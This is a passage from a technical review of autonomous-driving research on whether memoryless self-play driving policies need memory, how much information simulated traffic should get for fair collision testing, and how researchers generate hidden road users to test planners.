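A driver can often infer what unfamiliar drivers intend from how they move, but this requires observing them over time. GIGAFLOW's policy has no memory and acts only on the current observation, yet it beat the specialists on three benchmarks. Other researchers give their drivers a history of observations or a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. How much this helps is unsettled.

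### What one instant contains

A GIGAFLOW observation includes each neighbour's velocity, which positions at a single moment would not show. A real car's tracking software usually works out velocities by comparing successive sensor readings, so a policy without memory may still depend on other software that has memory.

A car's current speed, heading and position give good clues to its driver's intentions. A car moving at 5 m/s just before a junction is probably about to turn or stop, and one angled towards the lane marking is probably changing lanes. A network can learn these regularities in training and then guess intentions without remembering earlier moments.

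A driver without memory can't infer anything that depends on order or duration. A stationary car may be parked for the day or about to pull out, and Cornelisse and colleagues note that their GPUDrive drivers, which have no memory, cannot tell which. At an all-way stop, where drivers go in order of arrival, no single instant shows whose turn it is. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) tested memories of different lengths and found that about 8 s was enough at all-way stops and about 4 s in general driving. A driver without memory also loses track of a cyclist who disappeared behind a van two seconds ago. GIGAFLOW's policy didn't face this problem because nothing in its simulator blocks the view.

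### Estimating acceleration from two speeds

Acceleration is the simplest thing that memory can recover, because two speed readings are enough for an estimate. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, the error of the estimate is

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_v}{\Delta t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between the readings. With an error of 0.2 m/s per reading:

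| Time between readings | Error of the estimate | Distance driven meanwhile at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.4 m/s² | 3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m/s² | 7.5 m |
| 1 s | 0.3 m/s² | 15 m |

At the shortest interval, a car that holds its speed appears to brake at 2.8 m/s² or harder in about 16% of readings. A driver that trusted these estimates would repeatedly brake unnecessarily. At 0.5 s, the estimate is accurate enough to detect ordinary braking, but it lags. If the car ahead started braking at 6 m/s² only 0.1 s before the second reading, its speed has dropped by 0.6 m/s and the estimate is only 1.2 m/s².

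Hard braking can be detected soonest. A deceleration of 6 m/s² is more than four times the error in the estimate after 0.2 s, while one of 1 m/s² is less than twice the error even after 0.5 s. Fitting a straight line to six readings over 0.5 s, instead of subtracting the first from the last, reduces the error slightly, from 0.57 to 0.48 m/s². A steady bias in the speed sensor has no effect, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another.

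Self-play simulators usually report exact speeds, so two readings 0.1 s apart give the exact average acceleration over that interval. Experiments in such simulators will therefore tend to overstate how quickly memory helps on a real road.

### Frequent decisions and wide gaps

A driver can follow another car safely without knowing its acceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at speed $v$ behind a car at speed $v_l$, both can brake at $b$, and the ego vehicle starts to brake $\tau$ seconds after the other car does. To stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, it needs a gap of at least

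$$s \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2 - v_l^2}{2b}$$

The formula uses speeds and a gap, all of which GIGAFLOW's policy observes. It does not use current acceleration. A car that is cruising now may brake a moment later, so a follower that prepares for the worst case gains little from knowing that the car ahead is cruising.

The delay matters because a follower that notices braking later needs a larger gap. When both vehicles travel at 15 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 4.5 m if it notices the braking after 0.3 s, and 1 m if it notices after a fifteenth of a second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured 3 million km between incidents in a test where their policy decided 15 times a second, 4.5 times as often as in training. The outlines of the other vehicles were also enlarged in that test, which widened the policy's margins slightly.

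Wide margins delay a driver who has to cross someone's path. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s and has begun to brake at 2 m/s² to let the ego vehicle turn. It will stop after 25 m. With the errors above, a driver with memory could detect the braking after half a second. A driver without memory has to wait until the car's speed alone suggests that it is yielding. After three seconds the car is doing 4 m/s and is still 19 m from the crossing point, which would be unusually slow for a driver who meant to go through. Both drivers can turn safely, but the one without memory may wait two and a half seconds longer.

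Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of the GPUDrive drivers' test scenes and found high collision rates at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one car has to let another pass or make room for it. Memory might help there. But the drivers also had only nine seconds to reach their goals, which pushed some of them to squeeze past others, so haste could equally have caused the collisions.

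### Learning to recognise a type of driver

A recurrent policy could in principle learn to recognise an aggressive driver by watching, much as a belief planner does with explicit probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) found that a recurrent policy often needs help to do this. Their ego vehicle had to turn from a side road into the far lane of a two-lane road, where each driver was equally likely to be conservative and give way or aggressive and ignore the ego vehicle.

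The only early clue to a driver's type was how much the driver closed the gap to the car in front on noticing the ego vehicle. Conservative drivers shrank the gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive ones to between 0.4 and 0.7. Using this clue takes memory, because a single instant shows the present gap but not the original. Even with memory the clue is weak. Two thirds of each range overlaps with the other, so a single measurement of the change identifies the driver's type in one case out of three and otherwise gives no information about it.

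Ma and colleagues added a second network and trained it to infer each driver's type from past observations, with the simulator's true types as labels. The policy received the true types during training and the second network's estimates in tests. Compared with a policy that learned everything from reward, this raised the success rate by 140% with plain recurrent networks and by 70% with networks that also modelled which cars influence each other. When the two tasks shared part of one network, the extra information could become a distraction.

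The policy without the classifier also had a recurrent memory, so the experiment compares two ways of using memory and does not test whether a driver needs memory. It does show that a network may fail to use its memory when the clue is subtle and the reward comes late. The traffic was artificial, with two types of driver and a desired speed of 3 m/s. GIGAFLOW's random reward weights could supply similar labels in a larger simulator, but real drivers are unlabeled and vary in more than one way.

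### Drivers that copy their own past

Memory can worsen a driver that learns by imitation. If a recorded car waits 30 s at a red light and then moves off, a recording at ten frames a second contains 300 frames of standing still and one of starting. A policy that repeats its previous action is right in 99.7% of these frames, but when it drives by itself, it stops at the light and never starts again.

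*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) named the general problem, in which the learner picks up on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Its remedy, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises, is to train policies under many hypotheses about which inputs drive the expert, then test them in the environment to find the right one. The 2019 experiments validated this only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) took a narrower approach that treated the previous action as the known source of confusion and needed only recordings, rather than access to the environment. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem a "standing hazard" and says that no specific fix has been shown to work in another case.

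This objection applies much less to self-play. A car that never leaves the traffic light never collects its reward for reaching the goal, so reward training discourages copying. The objection applies most to planners that imitate human recordings. Students that copy a simulated teacher can use DAgger as a general remedy, which would be expensive with human experts.

In self-play, the greater risk is that a driver with memory overfits to its training environment. GIGAFLOW's red lights last at most 10 s in training, but some benchmarks have much longer ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy waits at those too, and they attribute this to its lack of memory, since it has no record of how long it has waited. A policy with memory might learn that every light changes within 10 s and treat a longer one as broken. It might also learn to interpret the exact braking patterns of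 its own copies, which people do not share.

Using history also takes more computing power. GIGAFLOW already handles more than 100 million feature vectors, the lists of numbers that describe neighbours and pieces of road, at every step. It recomputes them when needed because storing them would take too much memory. A history of five moments would multiply the data about neighbours by five. A recurrent network avoids most of that increase, but its training has to process the steps of a drive in order.

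### Drivers with and without history

Most recent comparisons come from planners that learn from recorded driving, and they suggest that a short history helps but a long one may not. *ORION* (2025) varied the number of slots that carry information from earlier frames and tested its driver in closed loop, where the car's actions change what happens next. Using 8 slots instead of none raised the driving score by about 3 points out of 100 but the success rate by only 0.26 points. Sixteen slots gave the best result, and 32 were markedly worse, apparently because they crowded out the current scene.

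*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) found a similar peak in performance. Its planner's collision rate was 0.13% with two past frames, 0.09% with three and 0.10% with four, although this test only compared planned paths with recordings. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports that a longer history does not guarantee better planning and warns about outdated information. Its planner, which selects which parts of the history to keep and also changes the training, had a 21.5% lower collision rate than the planner it was based on.

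The results are less clear for drivers that learn from reward. The teacher in *DriveZero* receives the current scene and four earlier ones, 0.2 s apart. In one series of self-play runs, adding history dropout, noise in the vehicle dynamics, and cars ahead that brake suddenly lowered the average score from 93.11 to 92.29. In runs that also used data augmentation, the same disturbances raised it from 92.24 to 92.40. No run tested history dropout alone, so its effect is unknown, and the score changes are too small and inconsistent to suggest a direction.

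The camera-based student in *DriveZero* is weaker evidence against memory than it looks, because a planner can score well on its benchmark without seeing the traffic. The student uses only current images and its own car's motion, and its best version scored 95.3 on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, where human drivers score 94.8. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's view of the current scene with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. The planner had no information about the traffic around it and still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras.

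This is partly because the planner knew its own initial speed and acceleration. In many scenes where it stopped correctly for a crosswalk or a red light, the recorded car was already braking, and the planner only had to keep braking. If a planner hardly needs to see the other cars to do well on a benchmark, that benchmark can't test whether it needs to remember them. The same change hurt performance far more on Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and runs in closed loop.

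Sisask and colleagues trained one network with a recurrent memory and one without, in the same simulator and for about the same time on the same hardware:

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Driving experience | 630 years | 57 years |
| Waymax, collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% |
| CARLA Longest6, vehicle collisions per km | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| CARLA Longest6, times stuck per km | 1.36 | 0.40 |

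The driver without memory collided less often than the one with memory, with a tenth of the experience. It also got stuck less often, which is surprising, since a driver that can't tell how long it has been waiting should find a standoff harder to break. But the two networks process their input very differently. The one without memory is a Transformer, which can relate every car to every piece of road, while the other first compresses each group of objects into a single summary. The comparison shows that this difference can matter more than memory, but it doesn't measure what memory adds.

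*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) gives clearer evidence that memory helps when information goes missing. In its experiments, a robot defends a goal in air hockey while its tracking of the puck cuts out. With no interruption, a policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and the best one without memory saved 90.7%. With a 400 ms interruption, the rates were 96.9% and 33.3%. Erasing the memory at the start of each interruption lowered the first policy's save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%.

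Driving is more forgiving than air hockey, but a car that passes behind a lorry disappears for longer than 400 ms.

### Hidden steering and grip in the Tartu study

A driver with memory could also infer how its own car responds to the controls. GIGAFLOW gives each driver this information, while the Tartu simulator hides it. The Tartu policies trained without random steering and acceleration gains failed in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

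A driver without memory can cope with a hidden steering gain by correcting its mistakes. Suppose it commands a steering angle of 5 degrees at 10 m/s and gets 4.5. In a car with 2.7 m between the axles, its heading is off by about 0.2 degrees after one step of 0.1 s. Without correction, the car would be about 16 cm off course after a second. But every observation includes the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, so the driver can turn the wheel a little further at the next step without working out the gain. A policy that always trained with exact steering has less need to learn such corrections, which may be why the policies without random gains failed.

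A driver can't correct a misjudgment of grip afterward, because once the car slides wide in a bend, it is too late. In a bend with a radius of 20 m, a car in the Tartu simulator can hold its line at up to 11.7 m/s on the most slippery surface and up to 16 m/s on the grippiest. A driver that can't tell the surfaces apart has to take every such bend at the lower speed to be safe. Memory would help only if the car had already come close to the limit of its grip, which a careful driver avoids.

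The Tartu result therefore supports varying the vehicles in training but doesn't show that memory is necessary. Both networks trained with hidden gains, and the one without memory completed more of its routes.

### A comparison that would settle it

No published experiment appears to compare self-play drivers in traffic that differ only in whether they have memory. Such a comparison would require training three versions of one network several times each, with the same simulator, reward and amount of driving. The first would see a single instant, as in GIGAFLOW. The second would also receive its neighbours' true accelerations, an option that TerraZero already offers. The third would have a recurrent memory but receive no accelerations. If the second did as well as the third, memory would be useful mainly for estimating acceleration, which a real car's tracking software could supply instead.

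The tests should include noisy speeds and cars that disappear behind others, since exact and complete observations hide both the drawbacks and the benefits of memory. They should also last longer than nine seconds and use traffic that isn't made up of copies of the policy. Erasing the memory halfway through a drive, as in the air hockey experiment, would show whether the driver uses it. That check can't replace training a version without memory, because a driver that suddenly loses its memory faces a situation it never trained for.

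A driver without memory can make up for what it cannot remember by keeping its distance, so collision counts alone would not show whether memory helps. Researchers could run each version at several levels of caution, which random reward weights make possible without retraining, and plot collisions against travel time. Memory would be worth including if it let a driver arrive sooner at the same collision rate.

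## What simulated traffic may know if a test is to be fair

A collision rate measured in a simulator depends on the surrounding traffic as well as the car under test. Test designers decide what information the simulated road users receive. Road users given too much information avoid crashes that people would have had, while those given too little cause crashes that no driver could have prevented.

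### How the other driver's information changes the result

Suppose the tested car misjudges a left turn and blocks the lane of an oncoming car. The oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s, is 30 m from the crossing point when the turn begins, and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The outcome depends on when its driver starts to brake:

| Information the oncoming driver receives | Distance left when braking begins | Braking needed to stop | Result |
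|---|---|---|---|
| The tested car's plan, one second before the turn | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² | stops gently |
| The tested car's exact position, with a reaction time of 0.1 s | 28.5 m | 3.9 m/s² | stops |
| The same position, with a reaction time of 1 s | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² | hits it at 24 km/h |
| The same, but a lorry hides the tested car for the first 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² | hits it at 42 km/h |
| Nothing, because the car repeats a recording | never brakes | – | hits it at 54 km/h |

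The tested car makes the same mistake in every row. A test with either of the first two drivers would record a successful turn, but a person might well have reacted as in the third or fourth row.

Ignorant traffic can also make a careful car look bad, as when a replayed car drives into one that has stopped for a pedestrian.

### Log replay, formulas and learned drivers

Replayed road users receive no information during a simulation. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay greatly overstates how aggressive real people are, because a replayed driver never leaves its recorded path for anyone. They consider traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model too accommodating.

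Suppose the tested car cuts in at 10 m/s, 10 m ahead of a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s. The simulated car could avoid contact by braking at 1.25 m/s². Suppose it is set to keep a time gap of 1.5 s and a standing gap of 2 m, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². The Intelligent Driver Model then gives a desired gap of 55 m and a deceleration of about 30 m/s², roughly three times what tyres can deliver. Even if the simulator limits braking to 6 m/s², the simulated car brakes almost five times as hard as it needs to. It also reacts instantly and uses exact measurements, so the tested car can pass despite cut-ins that would be dangerous in front of a human driver.

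However, the formula ignores vehicles to the side, and the cars it controls in Waymax follow recorded paths. If a recorded path bends into the space the tested car now occupies, the formula may not prevent a collision. The same traffic can therefore yield too readily to a car in front and endanger one beside it.

Learned traffic models usually receive a list of all nearby road users. Konstantinidis and colleagues give their model each road user's size, speed, speed limit and relative position, and a flag marking pedestrians and cyclists. To save computation, the program encodes each road user once per step and reuses the result for every driver. Hiding a car from one driver but not from another would require an extra filter for each driver. The drivers that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in GPUDrive see through obstacles, so in the left-turn example they could respond to the tested car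 while the lorry still blocked their view of it.

Simulated traffic can also cause problems by making its own mistakes. Cornelisse and colleagues report that in the two best entries to Waymo's 2024 traffic competition, simulated road users collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%. People in the recorded data rarely or never did either. Testers must then work out whether a crash came from a fault in the tested car or in the simulator.

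Such mistakes also make tests much longer. Suppose an improvement halves the tested car's collision rate, from 0.1% to 0.05% of scenes. With flawless traffic, testers would need about 47,000 scenes per version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If faulty traffic adds collisions in another 1% of scenes, they would need about 670,000.

### The independence rule in Waymo's challenge

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the realism test on which GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, has a rule about what traffic may know. Entrants submit 32 simulated futures for each scene. They must simulate Waymo's own car, which Waymo calls the ADV, as well as all the other road users, which it calls the world. The rule requires the probability of a simulated future to split up as follows:

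$$p(S^{\text{ADV}}_{1:T}, S^{\text{world}}_{1:T} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ADV}}\big(S^{\text{ADV}}_t \mid s^{\text{ADV}}_{<t}, s^{\text{world}}_{<t}, c\big)\; p\big(S^{\text{world}}_t \mid s^{\text{ADV}}_{<t}, s^{\text{world}}_{<t}, c\big)$$

Here $S_t$ is a set of positions at step $t$, $s_{<t}$ is all earlier positions, and $c$ contains the map and the first second of the recording. The first factor is the policy of Waymo's car and the second is the traffic model. Both depend on everyone's past positions, but not on each other's next move. The traffic can therefore respond to the tested car's movements but has no access to its plan, which rules out the first row of the table above.

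Montali and colleagues also give an example of an invalid entry, which computes each road user's path for all eight seconds at the start, so nobody reacts to anything that happens later. A valid entry moves everyone by one step, updates the scene and repeats.

The current challenge rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page still require the traffic model and the driving model to be "conditionally independent", meaning each may use the state of "all the objects in the scene" but not the other's next move. Waymo used the same wording in 2023. Its stated reason is that the traffic model could then, in principle, work with new releases of the driving software. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries.

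The words "all the objects" allow the traffic model to use the position of every road user, including those that a particular driver could not see, so the driver in the second row of the table is allowed. Entrants may also use one joint model for all the simulated drivers, which lets two of them coordinate in ways that two strangers could not. A traffic model built from copies of the tested policy could also satisfy the rule, although the copies would share all of its habits.

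In 2023, Montali and colleagues required simulated traffic to observe the scene every 0.1 s, but in 2024 Waymo's *Sim Agents* accepted models that observe it only once a second and fill in the steps between. With such a model, a simulated car moving at 15 m/s covers 15 m between observations without responding to the tested car.

A model can even score higher on the challenge by reacting more slowly. Montali and colleagues found that one prediction model, Wayformer, scored 0.338 for realism when run ten times a second and 0.575 when run twice a second. Wayformer had been trained only on recordings, never on the results of its own actions, so its errors probably built up faster when it updated more often. The winning entry was the only one trained in closed loop, where its own movements affected what it saw next.

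Some entrants removed collisions from their simulated futures, and one team did so by generating complete futures and discarding any that contained a crash. Montali and colleagues warn that this may remove crashes caused by the tested car and make it look safer than it is. If the car in the left-turn example crashed in 4 of 32 futures, the team could replace those 4 with crash-free ones and report no crashes. Removing collisions also makes the traffic less realistic, since real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls.

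Uploaded positions don't reveal how a model produced them. In 2023, Montali and colleagues checked each entry by hand against its team's report. They describe the technical rules as subtle and suggest running the traffic models with a driving policy that the entrants don't control.

Nocturne has a stricter rule about perception. Vinitsky and colleagues let designers share any information between drivers during training, including the drivers' goals, but at test time a policy may use only what its own driver can observe. A fair test needs both rules, because Waymo's hides the tested car's plan from simulated drivers and Nocturne's hides cars they can't see, such as those behind a lorry. Neither rule gives simulated drivers a human reaction time.

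### Who was to blame for GIGAFLOW's collisions

GIGAFLOW's designers examined every collision their policy had on two benchmarks, which shows how much a result can depend on the traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sorted the collisions by cause:

| Cause | Waymax, 44,097 scenes | nuPlan, 1,118 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of other road users | 104 (55.6%) | 6 |
| Scene began in a collision, or faulty data put an object inside the car | 78 (41.7%) | 9 |
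| The policy | 5 (2.7%) | 0 |
| Total | 187 | 15 |

In Waymax, the cars in the first row ran on the Intelligent Driver Model, and some swerved into the tested car. The scenes that began in a collision usually involved a pedestrian whose recorded outline overlapped the car's. In nuPlan, four of the six cases involved replayed pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them, and the other two involved road users who ran red lights. Even the five collisions blamed on the policy had other contributing causes. In one, the policy was trying to avoid a car approaching fast from behind.

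The Waymax scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving. Counting all 187 collisions gives one every 31 minutes, and counting only the five gives one every 20 hours. Because the difference is so large, someone independent should have sorted the collisions, but the policy's own designers did it. They published videos of the collisions, so others can check the sorting.

A program can verify that 78 scenes began in a collision by checking whether two outlines overlap at the first step. Leaving out only those scenes gives one collision every 54 minutes. The classification of the other 104 is less reliable because the designers had to judge that no driver could have escaped. If they were wrong about one in ten, the number of collisions attributed to the policy would triple.

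A program could also test the label "unavoidable" more strictly by rerunning the last three seconds before each collision with thousands of different manoeuvres and checking whether any of them avoids it. The program would have to sample the manoeuvres, because the policy has twelve commands and makes ten decisions in that time, which allows about 62 billion sequences. Finding one that avoids the collision would prove that it was avoidable, whereas finding none would only make it unlikely that it was.

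nuPlan's scoring program judged the policy more harshly than its designers did. It gave the policy 98.4 points out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The missing 1.6 points correspond to about 18 of the 1,118 scenes, while the designers found 15 collisions in all and blamed the policy for none. The score seems to be an average over several runs, which may explain part of the gap. But the program must have blamed the policy for most of the collisions that its designers blamed on others.

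The Waymax result also depends on which version of the simulated traffic is used. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues applied a published correction to the Intelligent Driver Model cars before the test, and a team that didn't apply it might get a different collision rate. On CARLA, they attribute 33% of the policy's infractions to traffic jams caused by the simulator's own cars, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road without reacting to anyone, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights.

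Waymax counts a collision in 0.61% of scenes for recorded human drivers and 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. Few of the human drivers' collisions can be real crashes, so much of a collision rate this low may come from errors in the data.

### What one car's sensors recorded

Waymax and the Sim Agents Challenge both use scenes that were each recorded by a single sensor-equipped car. A road user that the car never detected is missing from the scene, even if other road users could see it.

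Vinitsky and colleagues report that Nocturne uses only the vehicles present at the first step, because vehicles flicker in and out of the recordings. The recordings also capture too few traffic lights to work out the state of every junction, so the designers removed all scenes with lights, which left 134,453 of 487,004 scenes. About 3% of the vehicles have recorded paths that cross a solid road edge, and 2% start in a collision, mostly in car parks.

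Some goals look absurd in the simulator. A simulated driver may have to stop in the middle of a motorway because the real driver stopped there, behind a queue that the recording car could not see and that is therefore absent from the simulation. If the tested car runs into the stopped car, it has met a hazard created by missing data.

Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, which describes a related challenge, notes that a road user may be hidden at first and appear only later in the data. The Sim Agents rules exclude these late arrivals from the simulation. This makes the test easier because nobody new can emerge from behind a lorry, however fast the tested car drives past it. Montali and colleagues recognised in 2023 that planners need to be cautious where someone may emerge, and they planned to include late arrivals in a later version, but the current rules still exclude them.

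The gaps also affect the traffic models that learn from these recordings. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, argue that when a model is trained only on positions, its data show a driver slowing down at a blind corner but not what blocks the driver's view. Their traffic model also uses lidar scans. One network predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied over the next eight seconds, and a second uses this prediction to generate everyone's movements.

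To test the effect of hidden road users, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues drew lines of sight from the recording car in nuPlan scenes. They counted how often a road user was hidden from it but still present in the data. This can happen because software labels the recordings after the drive, so a car's path can continue through a period when the sensors could not see it. They then divided the scenes into three groups of equal size, with low, moderate and high occlusion and similar numbers of road users. These are the collision rates of the simulated traffic in the high-occlusion group:

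| Traffic model | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Positions only | 58.01% |
| Nexus, an earlier published model | about 51% |
| Positions and lidar | 42.68% |
| AutoWorld | 14.63% |

The two models without lidar became much less realistic as occlusion increased, while AutoWorld declined far less. Across all nuPlan scenes, AutoWorld's collision rate was 8.14% and Nexus's was 27.19%.

At rates like these, a tester using one of the other models could hardly tell the tested car's failures from the simulator's in the scenes where hidden road users matter. But better perception may not explain all of AutoWorld's advantage. When AutoWorld generates several futures, it favours those without collisions, a step that resembles the filtering Montali and colleagues warned about. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not measure how much of the fall to 14.63% came from this step. Lidar also improved the simpler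 model, so some of the gain seems to come from sensor data.

The lidar scans in AutoWorld's experiment show the street from the recording car. A driver on the other side of the junction would see different things, so the experiment does not test whether each simulated driver has a realistic view. AutoWorld gives the simulator some missing information about the scene but does not settle what each simulated driver should know.

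Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran their simulated traffic with a car whose driving policy the traffic model did not control, much as Montali and colleagues had suggested. With a rule-based planner, the car collided with the traffic in 10.48% of cases for AutoWorld and 34.51% for Nexus. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.05% and 38.29%. Replacing Nexus with AutoWorld lowered the collision rate by 24 to 25 points, while replacing the learned planner with the rule-based one lowered it by less than four.

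### What a test report should state

Readers of a test report can judge a collision rate only if they know what the other road users observed. For each kind of road user, the report should state:

- which objects its input contained, up to what distance and number, and whether the program removed those out of its line of sight;
- whether it had access to the tested car's plan or goal, or ran a copy of its policy;
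- how often it observed the scene, and with what delay and error;
- whether it reacted to the tested car at all;
- whether it could enter the scene after the start.

The report should also say whether the testers discarded simulated futures with collisions or steered the traffic away from them. It should give the total number of collisions before anyone sorts them by cause, and say who sorted them and by what criteria.

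Researchers could find out whether a safety verdict depends on what simulated traffic knows, and how soon, by testing two driving policies, one cautious and one that relies on others to give way. Both would drive in the same scenes with three kinds of traffic. The first would see only what is in its line of sight and react after a human delay. The second would receive a complete list of road users without delay. The third would also receive the tested car's plan for the next two seconds. The researchers would have to train each kind separately, because a network trained on complete lists would take a missing entry to mean that no one is there.

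The less cautious policy might pass in the second and third kinds of traffic and fail in the first. Whether a car counts as safe would then depend on what information the simulated drivers have. If both policies instead had more collisions in the first kind but kept the same ranking, only a fixed pass mark would be unreliable. The earlier comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues suggests a stable ranking is more likely, since their self-play policy beat the rule-based planner in all five kinds of traffic. However, those kinds of traffic differed in much more than what the simulated drivers could see.

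The scenes would have to include the road users that a single car misses. Vinitsky and colleagues mention one suitable dataset, INTERACTION, which was not recorded from a single car's point of view. It covers several countries but is about ten times smaller than the other datasets. Simulated towns could supply the remaining scenes.

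## Testing for collisions with road users the car could not see

A simulator can give too much information to the tested car as well as to the surrounding traffic. If it gives the car's planner the position of every road user, the test can't show how the planner handles a cyclist hidden behind a van. Hiding the cyclist is easy, but making the cyclist emerge at a useful moment is harder.

Suppose a road user comes into view $T$ seconds before a car travelling at speed $v$ would reach it. The car then has $vT$ metres left, so the earlier condition for stopping in time, with a delay $\tau$ before braking and a deceleration $b$, becomes

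$$T \ge \tau + \frac{v}{2b}$$

If a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, it can stop before an obstacle that appears at least 1.2 s ahead at 30 km/h, or 1.7 s ahead at 50 km/h, measured as travel time at its initial speed. A cyclist who appears 1.4 s ahead therefore tests the car's reaction at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, braking after the cyclist appears can't prevent the crash, so the test shows whether the car slowed down beforehand.

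Testers have to create situations in which a car is about to collide with a road user it cannot see, because recorded traffic rarely contains them. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) replayed 33,648 Waymo scenes and found only three in which a hidden vehicle was on a suitable collision course with a simulated car.

### Controlling when the road user appears

OnCue adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to a recorded scene in four steps:

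1. A reference car drives the recorded route under the Intelligent Driver Model. It reacts to the recorded traffic but ignores the added road user, so its timing doesn't depend on the planner under test.
2. The tester chooses a point on the route and a reaction window, such as 2 s. If the reference car reaches that point 6 s into the scene, the road user must come into view at 4 s.
3. The program finds the first place on the road user's route that the reference car could see at 4 s, and works backward to a hidden starting position.
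4. A network trained on recorded movements proposes 64 paths. The program accepts one only if the road user stays hidden until it should appear and the reaction window is within 0.2 s of the requested length.

Visibility depends on rays from a sensor 2.3 m above the road with a range of 80 m, and the road user must be visible in three consecutive frames. In 90.1% to 96.6% of the accepted paths, depending on the type of road user, the road user both appeared and arrived within 0.2 s of the requested times. Vehicles were the hardest to place because they need a crossing lane that is hidden from view, which only 13.4% of requests had.

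Across all vehicle requests with a hidden starting position, OnCue matched the requested window in 40.2% of cases, and the best earlier program for generating dangerous scenes did so in 27.3%. In a comparison that used only requests OnCue had already fulfilled, OnCue matched 92.8% and each of the five earlier programs matched at most 42.1%.

For each scene, the program then tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering to find a safe one. If a combination is safe when the car starts it as the road user appears, the scene is "Reactive". If the car would have had to start earlier to be safe, at the moment it would have seen the road user if nothing had blocked its view, the scene is "Anticipatory".

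Ma and colleagues ran each planner twice, once with hidden road users missing from its input and once with the obstacles transparent. These are the results for 61 Anticipatory scenes with pedestrians:

| Planner | Collisions, blocked view | Collisions, transparent obstacles | Distance driven in 4 s with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| The same, driving more slowly | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
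| The same, with imaginary hidden road users | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver (learned) | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The 100% in the first row is expected, since this planner reacts only to what it sees and the program had found no safe reaction in these scenes. Driving more slowly led to half as many collisions as imagining hidden pedestrians, and the car covered more distance. Seeing through obstacles did not help LatentDriver. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the planner receives only objects within an area of 80 by 20 m, so a visible pedestrian can still be missing from its input.

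LatentDriver had another weakness: its collision rate with cyclists rose when the reaction window grew from 1 s to 3 s, while PDM-Closed's fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. In 29 scenes, LatentDriver missed the cyclist with a 1 s window and hit the cyclist with a 3 s one. It was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so with the 1 s window it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. A test with only that window would have counted these scenes as successful avoidance.

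The other vehicles in these scenes replay their recorded movements, so they can't yield to the added road user. In the comparison of programs, OnCue's added vehicles touched a replayed vehicle in 45.7% of cases. Leaving scenes with such contact out of the planner tests did not change the trends for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes a program that searches for the hidden vehicle that would be hardest for the car to handle, without fixing the timing in advance.

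The program first places thousands of possible vehicles and pedestrians in areas the car can't see. It gives each one a speed and a recent history, such as braking or turning, and runs the history backward. It discards any history in which the road user would have passed through space the car had seen to be empty. An average of 3,735 hidden positions per scene remained with one frame of memory, compared with 3,046 with 20 frames, or two seconds. The reduction ranged from 5% to 35% across scenes because some obstacles blocked the same area the whole time.

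The program then searches for

$$\min_{\tau_h}\,\max_{\tau_e}\; J(\tau_e, \tau_h)$$

where $\tau_h$ is the hidden vehicle's future path, $\tau_e$ is the car's response and $J$ scores the car's progress, comfort and clearance, with a collision counting as minus infinity. For every hidden path that would hit the car on its current plan, the program finds the car's best response. It then picks the hidden path that leaves the car with the lowest score, gives the car its best response as a new plan, and searches again until the score stops falling.

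Tan and colleagues tested this on eight Waymo scenes. In six, the program found both a hidden vehicle that would have hit the car if the car had kept to its original plan and a way for the car to escape. The car's final scores in these scenes ranged from 84.7 to 96.3, compared with 100 for an undisturbed drive. In the other two scenes, the program found no legal path that led to a collision, although a longer search might have found one.

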